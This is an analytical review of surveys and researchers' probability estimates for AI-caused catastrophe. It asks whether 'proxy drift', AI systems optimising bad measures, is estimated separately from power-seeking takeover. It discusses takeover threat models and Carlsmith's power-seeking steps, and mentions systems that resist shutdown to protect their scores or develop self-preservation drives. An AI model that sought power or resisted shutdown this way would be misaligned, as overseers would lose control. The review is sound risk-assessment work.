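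The closest thing to a later split of the total risk is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers a wider group of experts and sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 specialists in AI risk over three rounds in late 2025, showing them each other's answers and reasons between rounds. The experts estimated how much harm each of 24 kinds of risk would do by 2030. "Catastrophic" harm could mean more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion, or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy.

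Proxy drift doesn't have its own category there either. "AI misalignment" includes both systems that exploit flaws in their targets and systems that seek power, which the 2020 organisers had tried to keep separate. "Loss of human agency" covers people handing key decisions to AI until they lose control over their lives, with or without a bad proxy. The experts gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks, and 9% if they took practical, cost-effective measures.

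Under those measures, the chance for loss of human agency was between 5% and 10%, since all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance and only five others stayed above 10%. The experts rated only the risks they claimed expertise in, so different people produced the figures for loss of agency and misalignment, and the two categories overlap. The figures therefore don't establish that experts took gradual loss of control about as seriously as misalignment. They are also useless as estimates of existential risk, because the threshold for catastrophe was low and the deadline was short. Saeri and colleagues warn that their severity scale may suit attacks and other security threats better than gradual social change, which is easy to underrate when the question stops at 2030.

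## What AI researchers outside the safety field say

People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to become AI safety researchers, so the field's high estimates of the total risk may partly reflect who joins it. Those estimates can be compared with ones from the wider AI profession. One team asked thousands of AI researchers about the same kind of catastrophe in several different ways, so the results can also be used to test how question wording affects the answers, which the safety surveys were too small to do.

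In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues during the previous year. The survey is part of a series that Katja Grace runs at AI Impacts. The team wrote to about 20,000 people, and 15% took part. They answered in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

### Three versions of one question

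Respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person answered one of three randomly assigned versions of the question, which differed in the cause or the deadline.

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
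| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The version about inability to control AI drew the highest figures, as it had in 2022, when its mean was 20.5% and the broad version's was 15.7%.

For a single person, this would be incoherent. Losing control of AI systems is one of the ways in which advances in AI could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so

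P(catastrophe because humans can't control AI) ≤ P(catastrophe because of AI).

Someone who put 10% on the left and 5% on the right would be inconsistent, because the outcome on the right includes the one on the left. No respondent gave both answers, because nobody saw more than one version of the question. But respondents were assigned to versions at random, so the groups should have had similar beliefs. In groups this large, chance alone would produce a gap as big as the 3.2 points between the first two means less than one time in a hundred, so the wording is the most likely cause.

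The medians exaggerate the effect. Many people answered either 5% or 10%, and the median jumps from 5% to 10% once at least half of a group answers 10% or more. That share was 47% in the first group and 51% in the second, so a difference of about 4 percentage points doubled the median.

Grace and colleagues don't explain the gap. Naming a cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine, as in experiments where people rated natural deaths as more likely when they saw the diseases listed. Some respondents may also have read the broad question too narrowly, for instance by picturing machines that kill people and forgetting a slow loss of control.

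Adding a few words about the mechanism raised the mean estimate by about a fifth. The same proportional increase in the 2020 survey of safety researchers would have raised a scenario from 16% to 19%, above the 18% that proxy drift received. But that survey described a mechanism for all three misalignment scenarios, so much of the effect probably cancelled out, unless respondents found some mechanisms easier to picture than others.

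Nearly everyone in the 2023 survey also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", on the assumption that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The worst outcome received a median of 5%. Its mean was 9%, well below the means from the three direct questions, even though the assumption should, if anything, have raised it.

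Partition dependence, the tendency to spread probability evenly across the options offered, could account for this. An equal share is a fifth when respondents are given five outcomes, and a half when they are given only one to accept or reject. But some respondents may have considered a future in which people survive without power "on balance bad" rather than "extremely bad". If so, they would probably have put most cases of proxy drift under "on balance bad" too.

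AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction. The team included disempowerment to cover futures that amount to the end of humanity even if people are still alive. Some respondents mentioned such outcomes in their comments. Grace suspects that people think of different causes when they read "extinction" than when they read "disempowerment", which would matter a great deal for proxy drift. The 5% median could include a fair amount of risk from proxy drift or almost none.

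### Where misaligned goals ranked among other concerns

About half of the respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ordered the scenarios from most to least extreme concern in the journal version of the paper, published in October 2025. False information, such as deepfakes, came first.

Two of the eleven scenarios involve AI systems with the wrong goals. One, in which a powerful AI system has goals that are "not set right" and causes a catastrophe, ranked seventh, just behind biased systems making unjust situations worse. The other, in which people have less say in decisions because misaligned AI systems have gained a great deal of power, ranked tenth. The only scenario ranked lower was people struggling to find meaning in life after almost all work has been automated.

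The tenth item is closest to proxy drift, because it involves many systems and ends with people losing influence. But it doesn't mention easily measured goals, and respondents could imagine the systems gaining power either by seizing it or because people kept handing them more work. The ninth item, in which near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless, is closer to gradual disempowerment and doesn't require misaligned goals.

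Those low rankings don't mean that respondents thought the scenarios unlikely. Grace and colleagues point out that people may be concerned about a scenario because it would be disastrous, because it is probable, or both, and that the answers don't show which. Even the least worrying of the eleven scenarios was a substantial or extreme concern for more than 30% of respondents. Some earlier events in Christiano's Part 1 also ranked much higher than its ending. For example, 79% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI systems manipulating public opinion on a large scale.

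Other questions came closer to the idea behind proxy drift. Some respondents read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that a very capable system may deliver "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of these, 41% called this a very important problem and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. A majority also thought it was harder than other problems in AI, though respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today. Respondents who agreed with Russell could have been thinking of a police algorithm that lowers recorded crime by misclassifying thefts or of a single superintelligence with a badly specified goal, since his warning applies equally to both.

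### Asking about worries instead of probabilities

A team at University College London (UCL) avoided probabilities. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses, collected in June and July 2024, from people who had recently posted AI papers online. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote a reply. The team sorted the replies into 51 categories, placing some in two or three.

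Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control accounted for 4.0%, existential risk for 3.4% and disempowerment for 1.0%. Together, these last three made up at most 8.4%, and less if any answer fell into more than one of them.

There was no category for proxy drift, and the answers most like it could have gone into several. One respondent worried about "widespread delegation of important decision-making to AI algorithms with little human involvement", which is how Christiano's Part 1 begins. The team put this under the lack of human oversight (1.9% of the answers). Others worried about people relying on AI too much (3.3%) or about companies developing it for profit instead of the public good (3.2%). Any of these answers could refer to a permanent loss of human influence or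 just to a bad customer-service chatbot.

Ananya Karanam, a member of the team, presented the results to the public under the title *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered, "Our survey suggests not". The survey doesn't establish this, because respondents could name only one worry. A researcher who thinks that AI will almost certainly be used for fraud and has a 5% chance of ending civilisation might reasonably answer "fraud". In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, which could be true even if very few of them would name extinction as their top worry.

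The UCL results show that existential risk is not most AI researchers' main concern, and that the worry varies with their other beliefs about AI. About half of the respondents thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and around 5% of that group worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

### The dispute over asking for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the way Grace's team at AI Impacts framed its 2023 survey undermines the value of the findings. They say the team treated AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They also argue that asking for the probability of extinction reveals very little about how uncertain and divided researchers are, and leaves no room for those who would describe the risks in other terms. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

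Grace had already defended the method in October 2025, in AI Impacts' FAQ. She argued that guessing about the future is unavoidable, because a government that rushes or regulates a technology is implicitly guessing how large its benefits and harms will be. Without trustworthy models, she argued, the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated ones. She also thought the answers were useful even if the forecasts were poor, because people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the survey disproved this. But she described the numbers as rough estimates that need more careful analysis.

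The two sides disagree less than it seems about how well AI researchers can predict the future. Some of the best reasons to doubt the researchers' forecasts come from AI Impacts' own results. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every *occupation* until 2116. The two questions differed in a few other ways, but it is hard to see why machines that can do every task should need almost 70 more years to do every job.

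The complaint that probabilities hide disagreement is weaker. In the 2023 survey, individual estimates of extinction or disempowerment varied greatly, and 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. A question about one main worry can't show that a single person is uncertain in this way. But respondents who found the question itself misguided could only skip it or leave a comment.

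Grace's team also checked whether the organisation's interest in existential risk had attracted an unusually worried sample. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit at the questions on extinction. Those who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everybody else. This is good evidence that a concerned minority didn't produce the median. The evidence is weaker for the means, which a few very high answers can raise.

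The UCL sample may have a larger problem of this kind. Grace puts its response rate at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The higher figure includes every survey started, and the lower one includes only the responses O'Donovan's team analysed. About 5% of the people UCL invited completed the survey, while 14% reached the last question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Grace's team also paid respondents, partly to attract people with no particular interest in the subject.

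People who write "5%" may also not mean it literally. In a 2023 study, some college graduates saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities for human extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who answered in the usual way. Grace replied that AI researchers who meant one in a million would have rounded to 0% or 1%, and that such a misunderstanding wouldn't explain why so many answered 10% or more. That seems right about tiny probabilities, though some people may still use 5% to mean only "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

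Neither survey shows how likely researchers think a catastrophe from proxy drift alone would be, which matters more here than the dispute. The AI Impacts survey asked for probabilities but mostly combined the routes to catastrophe. The UCL survey let people describe a route but didn't ask how likely it was.

### Newer surveys

Grace ran another round of her survey in 2024. When AlexChalk asked for more recent surveys in July 2025 (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*), she replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". Her FAQ still listed them as "coming soon" that October, and they do not appear to have come out since.

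Support for slowing AI development has probably grown among AI researchers since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions differ, so the increase may be smaller than it looks. Wanting a slowdown also doesn't necessarily mean fearing proxy drift, since people can want one because they fear unemployment, cyberattacks or a takeover.

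The probabilities experts gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* implied that a catastrophe in which AI kills 10% of the world's population is about five times as likely if AI progresses rapidly as if it progresses slowly. Some of the experts expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before that many people died. But a survey about deaths misses most of proxy drift, which Christiano expected people to survive. Proxy drift may also not cause the smaller disasters that would prompt those rules.

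### Belief in power-seeking

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked directly about power-seeking, but not about a catastrophe caused by it. About 650 people rated how likely each of eleven traits was to appear in at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. By contrast, 82% thought it likely or very likely that at least some of these systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals.

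AI researchers seem to have found the behavior that could lead to proxy drift, achieving goals in unexpected ways, more plausible than the behavior that could lead to influence-seeking. But an unexpected way to achieve a goal can also be a new drug or a better chess move, and a system that secretly seeks influence would presumably find unexpected methods too.

Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found more support for something like power-seeking. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and roughly 10% replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), before and after reading a short passage about AI. These are some of the answers from before the reading, which changed opinions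 very little.

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
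| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The safety researchers differed sharply from the academics about switching AI off, but only slightly about whether such drives would emerge. There were too few of them to conclude from this that their fear of losing control doesn't depend much on AI systems developing a will to survive. They made up only 9.3% of the sample, or about eight people, and all their averages are consistent with exactly seven respondents. If one of the seven had chosen an answer three points lower on the first statement, the group's average would have been 3.29, below that of the academics.

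About half of the experts overall accepted one premise of the influence-seeking scenario. Field didn't ask about the rest of it, such as whether developers would fail to remove the behaviour. The 51% is consistent with the lower expectations in the AI Impacts survey, because "sufficiently advanced" systems might arrive long after 2043, and agreeing with a statement is different from giving it a probability.

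The 51% can't be attributed to influence-seeking alone, either, because some systems in Clarke's account of proxy drift resist shutdown to protect their scores, which is also a self-preservation drive of a sort. A respondent who agreed with the statement may have been thinking of Part 1 or Part 2 of Christiano's essay, but more probably had neither in mind.

In Field's data, people who see AI as a tool without goals of its own were more likely than others to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn AI off. They might have been expected to believe in a catastrophe from proxy drift alone, since tools can serve bad measures without seeking power. The correlations were not strong enough to rule out exceptions. One respondent said the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk is that it comes from rogue AI and not from "slow structural harms to society that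 accumulate". That view is closer than most to expecting a catastrophe from drift alone, but the respondent's examples were fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons.

None of these surveys measured how likely researchers think a catastrophe from proxy drift alone would be. A researcher could put a 5% chance on AI ending or permanently disempowering humanity, name misinformation as the main worry, and agree that advanced AI will try to preserve itself. That researcher could attribute all of the 5% to proxy drift without power-seeking, or none of it.

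## Interviews and individual estimates

Surveys rarely show what a researcher was picturing when they gave a scenario an 18% probability. This is clearer when researchers describe the catastrophe in their own words or publish a breakdown of their estimate. Joe Carlsmith, Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch have all estimated the probability of particular routes to catastrophe, but none of them gives a separate estimate for proxy drift.

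### Seventeen open answers

In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) describes his interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and, if so, "what is the most likely way this could happen?" He offered no list of scenarios, so respondents could answer in their own terms. Most used Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, which includes futures where people survive.

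The most common answer was a takeover by misaligned AI. Seven respondents accepted this scenario to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. McLean counted only people who brought up a view themselves, and not every topic came up in every interview, so the other eight weren't necessarily undecided.

Some respondents described slower catastrophes. Daniel Filan imagined AI systems running an economy that hardly needs people and is roughly but not quite compatible with human life. In his scenario, it stops making sense at some point for humans to be in charge. His best guess was that people would end up in something like a wildlife preserve, perhaps with Australia to themselves and no say over anything else.

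Nora Belrose worried more about inequality. Most people can sell their labour, which limits how poor they can get, but that limit may disappear if AI does everything better. She put the chance of extreme inequality becoming locked in at around 5%, and of an AI takeover at around 1%. Gillian Hadfield, who studies how AI systems could learn social rules, feared a collapse of trust. If banks and courts come to depend on AI systems that don't reliably follow rules, people may withdraw from those institutions as depositors do in a bank run, and the economy might never recover.

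In all three stories, people lose a great deal without any AI system seizing power, but the causes differ. In Filan's story people become unnecessary, in Belrose's a few people keep the gains, and in Hadfield's AI systems never learn how to behave.

### Whether anyone blamed a measure

No respondent in McLean's account traced the catastrophe to AI systems optimising a bad measure. David Krueger, an AI researcher, came closest. He thought the underlying problem was that humanity is bad at coordinating. He said that people have no agreed way of combining their preferences, and that many things can corrupt the process of finding out what those preferences are. That is a proxy going wrong, but Krueger expected the result to be an out-of-control replicator much like the conventional picture of a superintelligence. The 2020 questionnaire's description of proxy drift excluded cases that ended that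 way, so his answer would probably have fallen under one of the two power-seeking scenarios.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, also discussed a measure, the reward signal that developers use to train some systems. He accepted that some systems might learn to act on something closely correlated with their reward, but denied that this kind of training inevitably produces systems that try to maximise reward. He was criticising an argument of Bostrom's, not describing a catastrophe.

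Turner was also one of the two who rejected the takeover story. He pointed out that a user can ask a language model for a small program in a few words and usually get what they had in mind, so these models have not turned out to be genies that take every wish literally. He thought that if an AI system ever takes over, it will be because a person told it to.

Turner's argument also counts against a simple version of proxy drift, in which AI systems follow their instructions literally. It is less of a problem for Christiano's version, because Christiano was worried about tasks that no quick test can check, unlike a small program that anyone can run to see whether it works. Turner expected a complicated mixture of changes that included a gradual loss of human control.

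Two other answers are less favourable to the drift-only story, because the respondents thought that only AI systems with enough agency were worth worrying about. They presumably would not have worried much about a society full of narrow systems serving bad measures.

Still, it means little that nobody blamed AI systems optimising a bad measure. McLean asked for the single most likely route, so a researcher who gave takeover 40% and proxy drift 35% would have answered "takeover". He also avoided technical detail, so someone who predicted a gradual loss of control may never have had to say what would cause it. He often had to push people to describe anything concrete. He also interviewed only 17 people. If one safety researcher in ten considered proxy drift the most likely route, a random sample of that size would include none of them about one time in six.

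This wasn't a random sample, either. McLean looked for senior people with varied opinions and backgrounds whom he could easily reach, which probably brought in more dissenters than chance would have. He approached several people at MIRI, but none took part. MIRI's researchers gave far higher estimates than the other respondents in Bensinger's 2021 survey, and the institute is closely associated with the takeover story. So that story is probably more popular among safety researchers than 7 out of 17 suggests. Everyone he asked also took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

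### Carlsmith's estimate for power-seeking AI

People in the field often sum up their worry in one number, their "p(doom)", which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains as shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. This number doesn't show how much of the risk comes from proxy drift. Some researchers have estimated one route to catastrophe separately, and Carlsmith did so in the most detail.

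Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the danger into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. By 2070:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build very capable AI systems that make plans and understand what they could do with power (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
- It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
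- Some of the systems in use seek power and do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion (65%).
- This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
- That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith set aside AI systems that have the wrong goals but don't seek power. His example was a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its goals, supplies only one of them during certain storms. This could do serious harm, but he saw no threat to humanity's whole future because the system isn't trying to gain or keep power. The example covers only one grid, so it doesn't answer people who think drift alone could cause a catastrophe if millions of such systems ran every part of society.

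His estimate still includes bad proxies, which he mentions as one reason it may be hard to control AI systems' goals. He also counts resisting shutdown as power-seeking. He later commented that he had meant the analysis to apply to almost any takeover story in which a system ends up seeking power, whether developers trained it on the wrong goal or it learned a different one. So his 5% includes Part 1 of *What failure looks like* only if the AI systems fight reform to protect their scores.

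A drift-only catastrophe might be most likely if Carlsmith's second step fails, meaning that people have no strong incentive to build AI systems that plan and understand power. He gave this a 20% chance, because collections of specialised systems might do the work just as well. Those systems would then play a large part in the economy, and they could spend decades optimising for bad measures without any concept of power. He didn't estimate how often such a world would end in catastrophe, since that wasn't his question.

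### The reviewers of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. The 12 published estimates ranged from 0.00002%, by the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, by Nate Soares of MIRI. The median was 2.75%, but the reviewers included academic philosophers and a software engineer, so this isn't a median for AI safety researchers.

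Like Carlsmith's own figure, these estimates leave out catastrophes that don't involve power-seeking. Thorstad could therefore have been very worried about proxy drift without contradicting his estimate. One reviewer, Ben Levinstein, wanted more attention to the possibility that people would give AI systems power voluntarily, which is how Part 1 begins.

Lifland (2022), in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, gave Carlsmith's six steps a combined probability of 30% and, unlike most, also estimated the probability of any existential catastrophe brought about by AI, at about 35–40%. The difference of 5 to 10 points must include misuse, war and all other causes, as well as any catastrophes from power-seeking AI that don't follow the six steps. For example, Lifland thought people might deploy a dangerous system even if it didn't look attractive.

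In his reply to Lifland, Carlsmith said that estimating the chance of a near-ideal future would require thinking about much that was outside his report, including people misusing aligned AI and futures that turn out mediocre without any obvious catastrophe. Some of the milder outcomes of proxy drift would fit that last description well.

A commenter under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* had asked Carlsmith for his total as well. The commenter argued that defining a risk narrowly lowers the estimate by moving some of the danger into another category, which can give readers a false sense of security.

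### Christiano's own breakdown

In April 2023 Christiano published a list of his own probabilities, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces. He defined powerful AI as AI that can make human labour obsolete, and considered the ten years after people build it. He gave:

- 22% to an AI takeover, of which 15 points were for systems built by humans and 7 for smarter systems that AI builds later
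- 9% to most humans dying for other reasons, such as a more destructive war
- 15% to humanity irreversibly ruining its future in some other way during a period of rapid change

These add up to 46%. Even the person who wrote the proxy-drift scenario did not give it its own figure.

Part 1 could belong in either Christiano's 15% or his 22%. His examples for the 15% were people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia, and making unwise commitments. A society run by AI systems according to bad measures might be such a dystopia. But Clarke came to think that AI systems that gradually end up in charge have taken over, and if that is right, Part 1 belongs in the 22%. Assuming that every takeover involves power-seeking, Christiano's probability for drift alone could be anywhere from almost nothing to 15%, which is at most a third of his total. The 2020 survey's average share of 18%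 is below that maximum, so his breakdown neither supports nor undermines it.

One commenter, whose numbers were otherwise similar to Christiano's, was more sceptical about catastrophes without a takeover. They thought the world was very robust and that derailing it would take active effort. If so, proxy drift alone is less likely to cause a catastrophe, because it involves no such effort.

In a comment on *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, another reader objected that not every future is either good or irreversibly ruined. A dictator might rule for a thousand years before things improved. A society that suffered from proxy drift for centuries and then recovered would likewise not count towards the 46%.

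Christiano told readers to treat these numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might give 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. Only the 15% estimate for takeover by AI systems that humans build was closely related to his work.

### Critch's estimate for gradual economic displacement

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, considered a slow catastrophe more likely than a fast one. In 2024 he gave about a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result. He gave another 50% chance that people would survive that stage but gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out later, which leaves a 15% chance of survival.

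In the slow version, industries that machines need, such as mining, construction and freight, keep growing while those that serve only people, such as healthcare and farming, shrink. Eventually pollution, a lack of resources or armed conflict kills everyone, most likely between 2040 and 2050. This could happen even if the AI systems were perfectly obedient, because Critch expected between 1% and 10% of people to accept that machines would replace humanity, and to gain power by helping them do so.

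Critch separated the two routes much as the organisers of the 2020 survey had separated proxy drift from takeover. If people first lose control of an AI system and the economy then squeezes them out, that counts towards the 35%. So the 50% is for displacement without an earlier loss of control. Among the 65% of futures in which humanity survives the first stage, the chance of dying out later is

50 / 65 = 77%.

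Critch's 50% is the closest any of these researchers came to an estimate for drift alone, but it is for a different event. It requires everyone to die, whereas Christiano thought people would probably survive Part 1. Displacement in Critch's story also happens mainly because some people are willing to let it, and doesn't require misleading measures. The two stories overlap where AI systems pursue profit or output as a stand-in for human welfare. Critch's figure could be too low as an estimate of proxy drift because it excludes futures where people survive without influence, or too high because it can include extinction without misleading measures.

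A commenter doubted that displacement would have time to kill anyone, because AI advanced enough to run a whole economy would also make it easy to wipe out humanity quickly, on purpose or by accident. Critch agreed that a sudden loss of control was the more likely cause of any extinction within the next decade, but his estimate covered the period up to 2050.

The same objection applies to proxy drift, since a slow catastrophe can happen only if a faster one hasn't happened first. If someone eliminated the 35% risk from early AGI, and the risk to those who survive that stage stayed at 77%, Critch's probability for displacement would rise from 50% to 77%, even though he had learned nothing new about displacement.

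### Duvenaud and Krueger

Krueger and David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment" with Kulveit and others. The paper warns that humanity could permanently lose its influence without an AI takeover. Neither Krueger nor Duvenaud appears to have published a probability for that route alone.

Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview recorded in August 2025, where doom means the destruction of much of what humanity values. Krueger thinks human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course, according to Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* Both estimates are second-hand and cover the total risk, not the risk from proxy drift alone. Krueger's also assumes that governments don't change course, so it can't be compared directly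 with estimates, such as Christiano's, that already allow for efforts to prevent a catastrophe.

### Why subtraction doesn't isolate proxy drift

The table includes only estimates that the researchers published themselves.

| Researcher and date | Event | Probability | Does it include proxy drift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, April 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 5%, later more than 10% | Only if the AI systems seek power |
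| Lifland, 2022 | The same event | 30% | Only if the AI systems seek power |
| Lifland, 2022 | Any existential catastrophe brought about by AI | 35–40% | Yes |
| Christiano, April 2023 | AI takeover | 22% | Overlaps, if a gradual loss of control counts as takeover |
| Christiano, April 2023 | Other irreversible damage, apart from mass death, within ten years of powerful AI | 15% | Overlaps |
| Critch, 2024 | Extinction after losing control of an early AGI system | 35% | Excludes drift-only |
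| Critch, 2024 | Extinction through gradual economic displacement | 50% | Overlaps, but only if everyone dies |

Subtracting someone's estimate for takeover from their total does not give their estimate for proxy drift. For Christiano, the subtraction leaves 24% (46% − 22%), but 9 of those 24 points are for mass deaths from causes such as war and terrorism, and the other 15 include bad decisions and dystopias that have nothing to do with proxy measures. The 22% for takeover may also include some of what he would call proxy drift.

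Even if every power-seeking case belongs under takeover and every drift-only case outside it, subtraction gives only

total − takeover = drift-only + war and misuse + everything else.

Knowing the left side doesn't reveal how the right side divides.

Subtracting one person's power-seeking estimate from another person's total doesn't reliably measure the risk from other causes. Lifland's total of 35–40% is 30 to 35 points higher than Carlsmith's 5% for power-seeking, but Lifland attributed 30 points of his total to power-seeking, so most of the difference comes from their disagreement about that risk.

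A commenter under *Existential risk from AI survey results* compared Bensinger's survey with published estimates that differed in scope. Rohin Shah's estimate covered only "adversarial optimization against humans", an earlier estimate by Christiano covered one type of alignment failure, and Carlsmith's covered only the period up to 2070. The commenter warned readers to take the result with "oodles of salt".

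A small difference between two estimates is also less reliable than the estimates themselves. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith said that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he tried low and high values for all six steps, the result ranged from about 0.1% to 40%. Lifland's remainder is 5 to 10 points. If his total were right but his 30% for power-seeking were up to five points too high or too low, the remainder could be anywhere from zero to 15 points.
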